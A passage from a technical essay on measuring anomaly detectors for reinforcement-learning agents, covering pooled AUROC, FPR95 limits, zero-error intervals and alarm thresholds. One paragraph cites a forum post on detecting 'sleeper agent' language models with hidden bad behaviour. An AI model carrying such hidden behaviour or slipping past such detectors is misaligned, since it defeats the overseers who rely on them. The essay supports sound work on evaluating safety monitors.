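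Pooling can also make a useless detector look good. Suppose a detector can't tell clean steps from anomalous ones in either of two environments, but all its scores are higher in the second. If 90% of the clean steps come from the low-scoring environment and 90% of the anomalous steps come from the high-scoring one, the pairs break down as follows:

| Anomalous step from | Clean step from | Share of pairs | Correctly ordered |
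|---|---|---|---|
| high-scoring environment | low-scoring environment | 81% | all |
| high-scoring environment | high-scoring environment | 9% | half |
| low-scoring environment | low-scoring environment | 9% | half |
| low-scoring environment | high-scoring environment | 1% | none |

The pooled AUROC is $0.81 + 0.045 + 0.045 = 0.90$, even though the detector has only identified which environment each step came from. The FPR95 of 0.55 is less impressive, but it still looks better than guessing.

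Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), for example, studied neural networks that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. About 34% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Ranking patients only by which institution they came from gave an AUROC of 0.861 on the pooled data.

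A network trained on both sources reached 0.931 on the pooled data, but only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH. On X-rays from a third source, in Indiana, it reached 0.815. Much of the pooled value probably came from recognizing the institution. A separate network trained to do this identified the source of more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images.

A pooled test of RL detectors would have the same weakness if, say, most of the faulty recordings came from one robot and most of the clean ones from another. Using equal numbers of clean and anomalous steps in each environment, as in matched-time evaluation, would prevent this but wouldn't fix the problem of different scales.

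### When a pooled value is the right one

The appropriate calculation depends on how an operator will use the scores. According to *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026), an average of separate AUROCs suits scores that rank examples only within each task, while a pooled AUROC suits a common score that ranks examples across tasks. A company that monitors six kinds of robot with one shared threshold needs the pooled AUROC, but if it sets a threshold for each kind, the separate AUROCs are more relevant.

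Averaging AUROC across environments and computing it on pooled data can favor different detectors. One detector might have an AUROC of 1 in each of two environments but only 0.75 on the pooled data, because its scores are on incompatible scales. Another might have an AUROC of 0.90 in each environment, with scores distributed identically in both, and so keep 0.90 when pooled and rank above the first.

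Reporting both values shows where the errors come from. *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (2026), a study of image inspection, splits the fall in AUROC under changes such as dimmer lighting into the part lost within each condition and the part lost because scores shift between conditions. In the example of two perfectly separated environments, the whole loss of 0.25 comes from the shift, so rescaling the scores in each environment could fix it without a better detector.

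Even without differences in scale, pooling changes how much each environment counts. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example with one group of 10 cases and another of 90. The average of the two groups' accuracies is 85%, but the pooled accuracy is 81% because the larger group dominates it. According to the guide, switching between the two methods without saying so can produce differences larger than the improvement from a new algorithm. In RL, pooling would give environments with 1,000-step episodes about twice the weight of those with 500-step episodes.

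Score scales can differ even within one environment. Mittag and colleagues fit a new detector to each of the ten policies, so scores from different detectors may not be comparable. *Stratification bias in low signal microarray studies* (2007) describes a similar problem in genetics, where researchers train a classifier several times on different parts of their data and pool the outputs. Samples scored by different versions of the classifier can end up in the wrong order.

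### Why policies are the unit of replication

The 20 test flights of a single lander policy contain up to 6,680 anomalous steps for each fault and strength. Treating these steps as independent tests would make the margin of error misleadingly narrow, because neighboring steps are similar and all 20 flights share the same policy and a detector fitted to that policy's behavior. More flights would give a more precise estimate of detection performance on this policy, but they would not show what would happen with another policy.

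Mittag and colleagues trained ten policies per environment with the same procedure but different random seeds, and kept those that performed badly. For each policy, they recorded new episodes, refitted the detectors and set new thresholds, so each policy counted as one observation. To calculate a 95% interval, they resampled the policies with replacement 10,000 times and measured how much the average varied.

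Some results depend heavily on the policy. The occupancy-only detector, one of the fifteen, applies Mahalanobis distance to the state and action together. Its average was 0.871 on Acrobot (interval 0.866 to 0.876) and 0.877 on HalfCheetah (interval 0.798 to 0.938). The wider interval implies a standard deviation of roughly 0.11 between HalfCheetah policies, so a study with only one policy could easily have reported a value below 0.80 or above 0.95.

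Replication also makes comparisons between detectors more reliable, because each policy provides a paired difference. If two detectors were equally good, each difference would be as likely to favor one as the other. Randomly flipping the signs of these differences therefore shows how large an average gap chance alone would produce. In this test, ACTI's lead of 0.041 over PEDM was far larger than chance would explain.

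These intervals apply to new policies in the same six environments, not to new environments. ACTI's interval is 0.953 to 0.963, but its results in five of the six environments fall more than 0.01 outside that range. The standard deviation between environments is about 0.03, so a result near 0.90 in a seventh environment wouldn't be surprising.

### The same fault in two studies

Even results for the same detector, fault and environment may not be comparable across studies. PEDM's AUROC on dynamics scaling in LunarLander was 0.927 in OOD-RL-Bench, at a severity of 0.8, but 0.790 in the later study, which used different severities and policies.

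The severities probably account for most of the fall. PEDM's results at the five severities that Mittag and colleagues tested in OOD-RL-Bench average 0.791, almost exactly the later value. But the later study used different severity levels, so the match may be partly a coincidence. Running the old policy at the new severities would separate the effect of the policy from that of the severities.

The gap between detectors also widened. On this fault, the time-series features detector had an AUROC of 0.899 in OOD-RL-Bench, 0.028 below PEDM, and 0.723 in the later study, 0.067 below PEDM.

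### Results copied from one paper to another

Papers often reprint earlier results for comparison, and errors can enter that way. Nasvytis and colleagues tested DEXTER on Reacher after changing the mass of the arm. Aljaafari and colleagues list results for the same tests a year later:

| DEXTER, Reacher body mass | Minor change | Severe change |
|---|---|---|
| Nasvytis and colleagues, 2024 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
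| Aljaafari and colleagues, 2025, table | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Aljaafari and colleagues, 2025, text | not given | 0.76 |

The other eight DEXTER results for Reacher are identical in the two papers, as are all ten for PEDM. The two that differ match DEXTER's results for body mass on Pusher, the other robot-arm task in the same table. This is most likely a copying error, although the paper doesn't explain the difference and the researchers may have rerun those tests.

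The difference affects the comparison with DEEDEE, the detector that the 2025 paper introduces. DEEDEE had an AUROC of 0.72 on both tests. That is about level with DEXTER's 2024 values, 0.01 higher on the minor change and 0.01 lower on the severe one, but 0.13 and 0.16 below DEXTER's values in the 2025 table. If the difference is an error, it makes the 2025 paper's own detector look worse.

Nasvytis and colleagues (2024) also follow an unusual rule of reporting the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC, because they count a detector as successful whether anomalies raise or lower its scores. No result can then fall below 0.5. A detector that performs at chance might have an AUROC of 0.45 in one test and 0.55 in another, which average 0.50, but under this rule both count as 0.55. Choosing the direction also requires the true labels, which an operator wouldn't have. Mittag and colleagues report values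 below 0.5 as they are, including 0.439 for the Lyapunov-divergence detector on Breakout. The 2024 rule would turn that into 0.561 and raise the detector's average over the six environments from 0.630 to 0.651.

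## What a near-perfect value leaves undetermined

Even when a test uses realistic faults, matched times and sensible averages, a near-perfect AUROC or FPR95 leaves much undetermined. Both metrics reduce a whole ROC curve to one number, so detectors with very different weaknesses can have the same value. Both are also estimated from a limited number of flights, and the usual error bars are unreliable near 0 and 1.

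### How far one metric limits the other

If a detector has an FPR95 of $f$, with anomalies as the positive class, its ROC curve first reaches a true-positive rate of 0.95 at a false-positive rate of $f$. Because the curve never goes down, this point limits the area under it, the AUROC.

The largest area comes from a curve that climbs the left edge to a true positive rate just below 0.95, stays flat until the false positive rate reaches $f$, then jumps to 1. Its area is $0.95f + (1-f) = 1 - 0.05f$. A detector with this curve scores nearly 95% of the anomalous steps above every clean step. The remaining anomalous steps score below a fraction $f$ of the clean steps and above the rest of the clean steps.

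The smallest area comes from a curve that stays on the bottom edge as far as $f$, jumps to 0.95, and stays there until the right edge. Its area is $0.95(1-f)$. In this case a share $f$ of the clean steps scores above every anomaly, and 5% of the anomalies score below every clean step. Any real curve lies between the two:

$$0.95(1-f) \;\le\; \text{AUROC} \;\le\; 1-0.05f.$$

An identity in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC* (2024) leads to the same limits. Setting the threshold at each anomaly's score in turn gives false-positive rates that average 1 − AUROC. These rates are at least $f$ for the lowest-scoring 5% of anomalies and between 0 and $f$ for the rest.

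Rearranging the upper limit shows that FPR95 can be as high as $20(1-\text{AUROC})$. The table compares this with the FPR95 of a detector whose clean and anomalous scores are both normally distributed with the same spread:

| AUROC | Highest possible FPR95 | FPR95 with normally distributed scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 0.999 | 0.02 | 0.003 |

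The lowest possible FPR95 is 0 in every row, so a detector with an AUROC of 0.98 could raise false alarms on anywhere from 0% to 40% of clean steps.

A real detector's FPR95 can be higher or lower than its AUROC would imply if its scores were normally distributed. KDE's AUROC of 0.919 on the jammed engine would then correspond to an FPR95 of about 0.37, but the measured value was 0.509. PEDM's AUROC of 0.927 on dynamics scaling would correspond to about 0.34, but the measured value was 0.170.

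The limits are looser for an operator who needs to catch more than 95% of anomalous steps. At a true-positive rate of 99%, the multiplier is 100 instead of 20, so even an AUROC of 0.999 allows a false-positive rate of up to 0.10.

These limits also provide a quick check for errors. They are linear in $f$, so they also hold for averages over episodes, and they apply whichever class a paper calls positive. For example, an FPR95 of 0.05 caps AUROC at 0.9975, so it can't occur with an AUROC of 0.999. If a paper reports both, at least one is wrong or they were calculated on different data.

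### The 5% that FPR95 ignores

FPR95 doesn't depend on how far below the threshold the lowest-scoring 5% of anomalous steps fall. Suppose a detector scores 96% of anomalous steps above every clean step and can't tell the other 4% from clean ones. A threshold just above the highest clean score detects more than 95% of the anomalous steps with no false positives, so FPR95 is 0. AUROC is $0.96 + 0.04 \times 0.5 = 0.98$, so both values look excellent even though the detector can't identify 4% of the anomalous steps.

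In a flight with 334 anomalous steps, the threshold has to catch 318. A detector that needs 16 steps to react to a fault can therefore miss the first 16 every time and still have an FPR95 of 0, with an AUROC of about 0.976. Beyond that point FPR95 rises quickly:

| Steps missed after onset | AUROC | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.976 | 0 |
| 17 | 0.975 | 0.06 |
| 32 | 0.952 | 0.48 |

Doubling the number of missed steps from 16 to 32 takes FPR95 from perfect to poor, while AUROC falls by only 0.024.

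Neither FPR95 nor AUROC shows which steps the detector missed. Sixteen misses right after the onset could matter a great deal, but the same number scattered through a flight may not, since the detector catches the steps on either side.

If a researcher pools the steps of 20 flights, a detector can miss an entire flight and still have an FPR95 of 0. The 20 flights have 6,680 anomalous steps, and 5% of those is 334, the number in one flight. The detector could therefore detect every anomalous step in 19 flights and none in the twentieth without raising the pooled FPR95. Calculating FPR95 for each flight and averaging, as Mittag and colleagues do, gives about 0.05 instead, which is still small for a detector that missed one faulty flight in 20.

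Sometimes the two metrics together narrow down where the errors are. On feature dropout in OOD-RL-Bench, the time-series features detector had an AUROC of 0.998 and an FPR95 of 0.000. That AUROC means about 223 wrongly ordered pairs of clean and anomalous steps in an average flight. If FPR95 was exactly 0 in every flight, all of these errors involved the 16 lowest-scoring anomalous steps. They could all come from a single anomalous step that scored lower than two thirds of the clean steps. The first step after onset is a likely candidate, because the detector's window is still almost entirely clean then. The detector's first alarm on this fault came 0.9 steps after onset on average, which is consistent with this.

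When normal steps are the positive class, FPR95 instead ignores how high the top 5% of clean steps score. In a 334-step stretch of clean flight, 16 steps could score above every anomaly while FPR95 stayed at 0 and AUROC was about 0.95. If an operator raised the threshold to remove those 16 false alarms, the detector would miss every real anomaly before it eliminated any of them.

### What zero errors can establish

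An FPR95 of 0 means no clean step in the test reached the threshold, but the true false-alarm rate could still be above 0.

If each of $n$ independent cases has a probability $p$ of producing an error, the probability of seeing no errors is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on $p$ is the value that makes this probability 5%. That value is about $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. With no false alarms in 100 clean cases, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 3%.

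The difficulty is deciding what counts as a case. Twenty clean flights contain 6,680 steps at the matched times, which gives a limit of $3/6{,}680$, or 0.045%. Counting flights gives $3/20$, or 15%. (The approximation is slightly too high for small $n$, and the exact limit for 20 flights is 13.9%.)

If false alarms occurred independently at each step, these two limits would agree. At a rate of 0.045% per step, a flight of 334 steps has about a 14% chance of containing at least one false alarm. The limits differ when false alarms cluster. For example, one flight in eight might have an unusual bounce on landing, after which the detector flags nearly everything. Twenty flights could miss all such landings, and the true false-alarm rate per step could then be above 10%, hundreds of times the limit calculated from steps.

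The calculation also assumes a threshold fixed in advance. With FPR95, chance affects the threshold as well as the count of false alarms.

### How many independent steps a flight contains

Statisticians describe clustering with an *effective sample size*, the number of independent cases that would carry as much information as the correlated ones. For $N$ flights of $m$ steps, it is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{Nm}{1+(m-1)\rho},$$

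where $\rho$ is the correlation between two steps of the same flight. If $\rho$ is 0, every step counts. If it is 1, all the steps of a flight repeat the same information and only the number of flights counts. For 20 clean flights without a false alarm, the formula gives:

| Correlation within a flight | Effective number of steps | Upper limit on the false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,680 | 0.045% |
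| 0.01 | 1,543 | 0.19% |
| 0.1 | 195 | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 7.5% |
| 1 | 20 | 15% |

A correlation of only 0.01 between false alarms makes the limit four times as high. A test without any false alarms can't be used to estimate this correlation, so counting flights is the cautious choice.

Some detectors add correlation of their own. ACTI outputs the average of its last 20 scores, so consecutive outputs have 19 scores in common. Even if the underlying scores were independent, 334 of these averages would carry about as much information as 17 independent scores.

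An *episode bootstrap* doesn't require knowing the correlation. It resamples whole flights, just as the later study resampled policies, and keeps each faulty flight with its clean twin, which preserves the similarity between steps. The middle 95% of the recalculated averages form the interval.

The uncertainty interval around an AUROC can depend heavily on whether steps or whole flights are treated as independent. In OOD-RL-Bench, the Lyapunov-divergence detector had a null AUROC of 0.812, with a standard deviation of 0.122 between flights. Resampling the flights gave an interval of about ±0.05. A standard formula that treats all 10,000 steps as independent would give about ±0.008, which is roughly six times too narrow.

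The rule for zero errors applies to policies too. If a detector works on all ten policies in a test, it could still fail on up to about 26% of such policies.

### Intervals that shrink to nothing

The bootstrap fails to show the uncertainty in near-perfect results. If every flight has an AUROC of 1, every resampled set of flights also averages 1, so the confidence interval runs from 1 to 1.

The same happens with the DeLong method, a common formula for the uncertainty of an AUROC. It estimates the variance from how much the share of correctly ordered pairs varies between steps. When every share is 100%, the estimated variance is 0. The manual for the *ci* function in pROC, a widely used package for ROC analysis, calls this result misleading because the variance "is of course not null". The pROC source code includes a warning message for this case.

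Resampling can't produce a kind of flight that the test didn't contain. If a detector fails on one flight in 20, a test of 20 flights has a 36% chance of including none that it fails on, and would then give a perfect average with a zero-width interval.

Reporting that the detector ranked every pair correctly in 20 of 20 flights is more informative, because with so few flights the true share with an error could be as high as 14%. Another rough check is to add an imaginary flight on which the detector only guesses. This lowers the average AUROC from 1 to 0.976, which shows how much one unlucky flight could have changed the result.

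Values just short of perfect have a milder version of the problem. KDE's FPR95 of 0.006 on regime switch is an average over 20 flights, and it could come from one flight at 0.12 and 19 at 0. In that case, the lower end of a bootstrap interval would be 0, because about 36% of bootstrap samples would leave out the one bad flight. The upper end would depend entirely on that flight's FPR95.

### Comparing 0.998 with 0.999

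Tables often print the highest value in bold, so an AUROC of 0.999 appears to beat one of 0.998. A gap of 0.001 in an average over 20 flights can come from a gap of 0.02 in a single flight. Seven anomalous steps in that flight are enough to create it if one detector ranks them above every normal step and the other ranks them below.

More data doesn't necessarily resolve such a small difference. Even with sixty policies, the interval for ACTI's AUROC minus ACTI-Forward's ran from −0.004 to 0.001. Mittag and colleagues warn that this doesn't establish that the two detectors are equivalent, since the test may be too small to separate them. Results close to the ceiling tend to vary less. On Humanoid, ACTI's interval with ten policies was only 0.987 to 0.989, but that is still about as wide as the gap in question.

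If the gap between AUROCs of 0.998 and 0.999 is real, it isn't trivial. The first leaves 0.2% of pairs in the wrong order and the second leaves 0.1%, so the better detector makes half as many ranking errors, the same proportional reduction as going from 0.80 to 0.90. Because the values are rounded, however, the underlying error rates could be anywhere from equal to five times apart. Researchers comparing detectors in this range should report 1 − AUROC with enough digits and give an interval for the paired difference between the detectors.

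Even a confirmed halving of ranking errors may not matter to an operator, because the errors that disappeared could all have involved clean steps with middling scores, which no sensible threshold would flag.

### Measuring detection at low false-alarm rates

Privacy researchers faced a similar problem with *membership inference attacks*, in which an attacker tries to determine whether a particular example was in a model's training data. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) objected to judging these attacks by average accuracy or AUROC. In their example, one attack identifies a known 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else, while another is right 50.05% of the time for every user. Both have the same average accuracy, but the first seriously violates some people's privacy and the second is practically useless.

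One real example is a simple attack that assumes a model makes smaller errors on examples it trained on. On an image classifier, the attack was right 60% of the time overall. But among the 1% of images it rated most likely to be training examples, it was right only 48% of the time, slightly worse than a coin flip. Its overall accuracy came from recognising images that were *not* in the training data. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it identified no training examples.

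Carlini and colleagues therefore recommended reporting the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%. Later privacy papers have followed them. *Membership Inference over Diffusion-models-based Synthetic Tabular Data* (2025) reports true-positive rates at false-positive rates of 1% and 0.1% alongside AUROC, and *LeakBoost* (2026) treats AUROC as supplementary. *LeakBoost* also uses the *partial AUC*, the area under the part of the curve where the false-positive rate is low, on the grounds that a range is more stable than a single point.

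Alex Rozenshteyn brought the argument to AI alignment in the forum post *PSA*, a response to an Anthropic article on detecting "sleeper agents" (language models with hidden bad behaviour). Nearly all the article's detectors had AUROCs between 97% and 99%, and Rozenshteyn pointed out that such values make it hard to show that a new detector is better. Because rare events matter so much in alignment, Rozenshteyn asked researchers to report true-positive rates at false-positive rates of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.05.

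The same measure suits an RL agent that runs for long periods. A false-positive rate of 0.01 means about five flagged steps in a clean 500-step flight, and 0.001 means about one flagged step every two flights. The threshold depends only on clean scores, so an operator can set it before any fault occurs.

The true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate can reveal a weakness that AUROC and FPR95 do not. Suppose 1% of clean steps score above every anomaly and the rest score below every anomaly. AUROC is then 0.99 and FPR95 is 0.01. But at a false-positive rate of 0.001, the true-positive rate is 0, because a threshold that flags only 0.1% of clean steps is higher than every anomaly's score.

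The main limit is the amount of clean data. One flight has 334 clean steps at the matched times, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% allows no false alarms, and the highest clean score sets the threshold. Twenty flights allow six false alarms. Carlini and colleagues had 25,000 non-members in their running example, so the same rate allowed 25. Their separate images are also much closer to independent than successive steps of a flight. If the correlation within a flight is 0.1, it would take about 1,000 flights to match 10,000 independent clean steps. That is feasible in a small simulator but much harder with a physical robot.

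An attacker gains something from identifying even a few people, while a safety detector has to work on every serious fault. A true-positive rate of 95% at a false-positive rate of 0.001 would be an excellent result, but as with FPR95, the missed 5% could all belong to one kind of fault or one phase of flight.

### ROC curves on logarithmic axes

Carlini and colleagues also advised plotting the full ROC curve on logarithmic axes, and Rozenshteyn repeated the advice. *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective* (2026) calls such a plot the best way to analyse an attack's performance.

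On an ROC plot with linear axes, false-positive rates below 0.01 take up 1% of the width, so near-perfect curves are hard to tell apart in the top-left corner. A logarithmic false-positive axis from 0.001 to 1 gives each tenfold range a third of the width. Two detectors with AUROCs of 0.99 might then look very different, because one could catch 90% of anomalies at a false-positive rate of 0.001 while the other catches none.

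A logarithmic vertical axis is less helpful for a good RL detector because it spreads out the low true-positive rates typical of privacy attacks and compresses those between 0.9 and 1 into a thin strip. Plotting the miss rate, 1 − TPR, on the logarithmic axis instead makes the difference between missing 5% and missing 0.5% easy to see.

A logarithmic axis can't show zero, so a flight with no false alarms can't be plotted at its true rate. The far left of the curve is also estimated from very few clean steps, yet it takes up as much space as the well-measured part. The curve should therefore stop, or at least change line style, where the false-positive rate corresponds to only a handful of steps.

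### Looking at the worst steps and the worst faults

A near-perfect detector often makes few enough errors to examine individually. Taking the 16 lowest-scoring anomalous steps from each of 20 flights gives a list of 320. For each step, a researcher can record the step number, the state, the command and whether the fault was active. If most of the steps come just after onset, the detector is slow to respond. If the errors all come from one flight, the detector may have a weakness that the average doesn't show. If the fault was inactive on most of the steps, the labels may be wrong rather than the detector. A matching list of the highest-scoring clean steps would show whether false alarms cluster around events like touchdown.

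Such a list is useful for finding patterns, but it doesn't give a failure rate for future flights, and it contains only the failures the test happened to produce. Developers who fix each failure and rerun the same test will get a better score without learning how the detector does on new cases.

A detector can score near-perfectly on some faults and poorly on others. In OOD-RL-Bench, the time-series features detector's FPR95 ranged from 0.000 on its best faults to 0.945 on its worst. In the later study, DEXTER's AUROC ranged from 0.51 to 0.89 over the fifteen combinations of fault and environment outside the main average.

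A detector's worst result across faults can be a poor basis for ranking it against others. All eight detectors in OOD-RL-Bench had a worst FPR95 between 0.876 and 0.992, which is close to guessing. PEDM had the lowest, 0.876, but it comes from the fault whose labels could make even a flawless detector look poor. A table of results by fault keeps one nearly undetectable fault from deciding the comparison.

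Random error also lowers the worst measured AUROC. If all conditions are equally hard and their measured AUROCs differ only by random error, the lowest of ten will be about 1.5 standard deviations below the true value on average, and the lowest of forty about 2.2. A detector tested on more conditions can therefore have a lower minimum than an equally good one tested on fewer. To compare minimums fairly, researchers need to test both detectors on the same conditions and then rerun the worst condition on new flights.

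## From ranking scores to raising alarms in time

PEDM had the highest average AUROC and the lowest average FPR95 in OOD-RL-Bench, but it was the slowest of the eight detectors to raise an alarm. On average, it took 272 of the 334 steps remaining after a fault began, compared with 49 for the time-series features detector. Its FPR95 was only 0.008 on at least one fault, yet its average delay was at least 115 steps on every fault. Mittag and colleagues attribute the delay to how PEDM sets its alarm threshold, which affects neither metric.

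### Setting a threshold before any fault occurs

AUROC uses no fixed threshold, and FPR95 takes its threshold from the test anomalies. An operator therefore needs another way to set an alarm threshold before the first fault.

Most detectors in OOD-RL-Bench use a *percentile rule* like the 95th-percentile recipe described earlier. PEDM uses a *maximum rule*, which puts the threshold at the highest score on a held-out set of clean transitions.

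The maximum rule gives far fewer false alarms than the 95th percentile. If scores were independent, a new clean score would exceed the highest of $n$ earlier ones with probability $1/(n+1)$. With 3,000 held-out transitions, that is about one false alarm in every six 500-step flights, compared with 25 per flight for the 95th percentile. But the maximum depends on a single transition, so one hard touchdown can set the threshold for the whole flight, and more clean data can only raise it.

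Suppose the 334 clean steps of a matched comparison score between 0 and 1, except one touchdown step that scores 10. A fault then raises every score to 5. AUROC is 333/334, or 0.997, and FPR95 is 0.003. Both are near-perfect, but whether the alarm is raised depends on the threshold. If the held-out flights have the same pattern of scores, the 95th-percentile rule sets the threshold below 1 and raises the alarm on the first anomalous step, while the maximum rule sets it at 10 and never raises the alarm.

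A percentile threshold doesn't guarantee a high detection rate either. In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) tested ODIN, Liang and colleagues' image detector, using the same threshold for every set of unfamiliar images, one that accepted 95% of normal images. ODIN missed 4.3% of the images in one unfamiliar set, where its AUROC was 99.1%, and 50.9% in another, where its AUROC was 89.9%. A threshold chosen for the second set would have missed 18.5% of its images and rejected 18.5% of normal images, but choosing it requires images from that set.

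Humblot-Renaux and colleagues recommend setting the threshold on normal data or on anomalies that the final test doesn't use. In RL, those anomalies could be a family of faults kept out of the test.

### High AUROC, late alarms

In OOD-RL-Bench, the detector that ranked steps best was often not the one that raised the earliest alarm. The table shows the five faults where the two differed by more than a step or where the delay was long:

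| Fault | Highest AUROC | Its average delay | Fastest detector | Its average delay | Its AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics scaling | PEDM, 0.927 | 297 steps | time-series features | 27 steps | 0.899 |
| Gradual drift | PEDM, 0.869 | 326 | time-series features | 81 | 0.799 |
| Observation delay | PEDM, 0.697 | 323 | time-series features | 73 | 0.533 |
| Action-conditioned dynamics | PEDM, 0.636 | 334 | CUSUM | 146 | 0.470 |
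| Jammed engine | KDE, 0.919 | 45 | Mahalanobis distance | 32 | 0.889 |

On dynamics scaling, PEDM's AUROC was 0.028 higher, but its alarm came 270 steps later. Mittag and colleagues explain that many of PEDM's anomalous scores were higher than the clean scores from the same steps but stayed below the maximum-rule threshold until late in the flight.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to PEDM, because the two detectors used different threshold rules. A percentile rule would have made PEDM faster but caused more false alarms. In the November 2026 study, Mittag and colleagues used the 95th percentile for PEDM too, and the order reversed, with an average delay of 12.5 steps for PEDM and 38.9 for the time-series features detector. That study also used more environments and policies, and its main average leaves out dynamics scaling, so the threshold rule may not explain the whole change. Rerunning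 OOD-RL-Bench with a percentile threshold for PEDM would show how much of the change is due to the threshold rule.

### What an average delay includes

When a detector raises no alarm during a flight, OOD-RL-Bench records a delay of 334 steps, the whole period after fault onset. Such a flight has no detection delay to measure, but leaving it out would reward the detector for missing difficult faults.

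The average therefore mixes late alarms with missing ones. A detector that reacts after 10 steps in half of the flights and never in the rest has the same average delay, 172 steps, as one that takes 172 steps every time. PEDM averaged 297.3 steps on dynamics scaling, so it could have raised no alarm in anywhere from 0 to 17 of the 20 flights. On action-conditioned dynamics it averaged 334.0, so it raised no alarm in essentially every flight. The time-series features detector averaged 26.9 steps on dynamics scaling, so it failed to raise an alarm in at most one flight.

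The delay assigned to an episode with no alarm also depends on episode length. In the November study, a missed fault counts as a delay of about 333 steps in LunarLander and 667 in the walking robots, so a detector that misses the same share of faults in both has a longer average delay on the robots. Reporting the share of episodes with an alarm within 10, 50 and 100 steps of fault onset would avoid this problem and distinguish detectors that raise an alarm late from those that never raise one.

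False alarms can shorten the measured delay, because the first alarm after onset counts even if it is a false one. A detector that flagged a random 5% of steps would raise its first alarm about 19 steps after onset on average, sooner than the time-series features detector did on dynamics scaling. In practice, false alarms tend to come in groups, so a useless detector would usually take longer than 19 steps.

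Still, some of the delays in the table are probably partly due to chance. CUSUM was the fastest detector on action-conditioned dynamics, although its AUROC of 0.470 means it ranked anomalous steps slightly below clean ones. A researcher can check for this by also measuring the time to the first alarm from step 166 of each clean twin. If the alarm comes about as quickly in the clean twins as in the anomalous episodes, the delay isn't evidence of detection.

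### An earlier example on a robot arm

The same gap between ranking scores and raising alarms appeared in 2024, when Nasvytis and colleagues tested PEDM and DEXTER on Reacher, the simulated robot arm. They calculated AUROC from each detector's scores for individual transitions, but measured detection time with the cumulative variants, PEDM+C and DEXTER+C.

| Severe fault on Reacher | PEDM AUROC | PEDM+C detection time | DEXTER AUROC | DEXTER+C detection time |
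|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offset added to the action | 0.98 | 192.3 steps | 0.66 | 65.6 steps |
| Force vector | 0.98 | 200.8 | 0.69 | 55.2 |

On Cartpole, PEDM had an AUROC of 1.0 on both faults and PEDM+C needed only 1.1 steps.

When a detector raises no alarm in an episode, Nasvytis and colleagues record the maximum episode length as its detection time. They don't state that length for Reacher, but none of their detection times there exceeds 201.0 steps, so PEDM+C probably raised no alarm in nearly every episode with the force vector. They also don't say when the fault began in these tests (the random onset they describe is for their new tests with correlated noise), so the 192 steps may not be exactly how long a fault went unnoticed.

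The cumulative rule is a form of *sequential testing*, which weighs evidence as it arrives. Aljaafari and colleagues describe the original version, in which a running likelihood ratio compares normal operation with a specified alternative and the test stops when the ratio crosses either of two boundaries. An operator can't specify the alternative for an unknown fault, so DEXTER+C's running total uses only the scores $A_t$ and their clean average $\bar{A}$:

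$$S_t = \max(0,\ S_{t-1} + A_t - \bar{A}).$$

The detector raises an alarm when $S_t$ passes a threshold that only a chosen share of clean episodes should reach. This share is 1% for DEXTER+C. PEDM+C works the same way with PEDM's scores.

A few unusual clean episodes can make this threshold very high. Suppose 98 of 100 clean episodes score 0 at every step and the other two score 1 at every step. The clean average is 0.02, so the total in those two episodes reaches 196 after 200 steps, and the threshold for a 1% target is 196. A fault that raises every score to 0.9 has an AUROC of 0.98, but its total reaches only 176 in 200 steps, so it never triggers an alarm.

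Something similar may have happened on Reacher, although the published results aren't enough to confirm it. PEDM's scores may instead have fallen during these faults. The 2024 rule is to report the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC, so an actual AUROC of 0.02 would also appear as 0.98, but the running total would never grow. The success on Cartpole makes this less likely, since PEDM's scores must have risen there.

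### False alarms in a whole flight

In the November study, fourteen of the fifteen detectors flagged between 4.7% and 5.1% of clean steps, as expected under the 95th-percentile rule. That is about 25 flagged steps in a clean 500-step episode. ACTI had the study's lowest FPR95, 0.128, which would mean 64 flagged steps in a clean episode of the same length. ACTI would raise fewer false alarms at its preset threshold, but it would miss more than 5% of the anomalous steps wherever its FPR95 is above 0.05.

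How disruptive 25 flagged steps are depends on how they cluster:

| Pattern of false alarms | Average flagged steps per 500-step flight | Clean flights with an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Independent steps, 5% each | 25 | almost all |
| One burst of 25 steps in every flight | 25 | all |
| One burst of 250 steps in every tenth flight | 25 | 10% |

The last column matters most if the first alarm hands control to a backup system, but the number of separate bursts matters more if a person checks each alarm. For segment-level precision and recall, OOD-RL-Bench counts each unbroken run of flagged steps as one detection, so a burst of 25 steps counts once. Mittag and colleagues warn that false alarms can cause unnecessary shutdowns or lead operators to ignore warnings.

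To limit false alarms per flight, an operator can record the highest score in each clean flight and choose a threshold that few of these maxima exceed. If the threshold is the highest maximum from 19 clean flights, a new clean flight has at most a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding it, because any of the 20 flights is equally likely to contain the highest score. Lowering that chance to 1% takes 99 clean flights. If false alarms were independent across steps, a 1% chance of a false alarm in a 500-step flight would require a false-positive rate of about 1 in 50,000 steps.

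In the November study, the average delay was 131.8 steps for DEXTER+C and 46.4 for DEXTER. DEXTER+C may look slow partly because its threshold was set from episode maxima and meant to allow an alarm in about one clean episode in 20, whereas DEXTER's was set from individual steps and allowed an alarm on about one clean step in 20.

Calibration also has to use the same rule as deployment. In the pseudocode that Nasvytis and colleagues published for DEXTER+C, the running total can fall below zero during calibration but not during deployment. Suppose a clean episode scores 1 below average for 100 steps and then 1 above average for 100 steps. During calibration, its total falls to −100 and climbs back to 0, so its maximum is 0. During deployment, its total stays at 0 for the first 100 steps and then climbs to 100. A threshold based on the calibration maxima of such episodes would raise more false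 alarms than intended.

### Smoothing trades speed for accuracy

The 20-step average that raised ACTI's AUROC in the November study also delayed its alarms. Mittag and colleagues report these values for the four main faults at medium strength:

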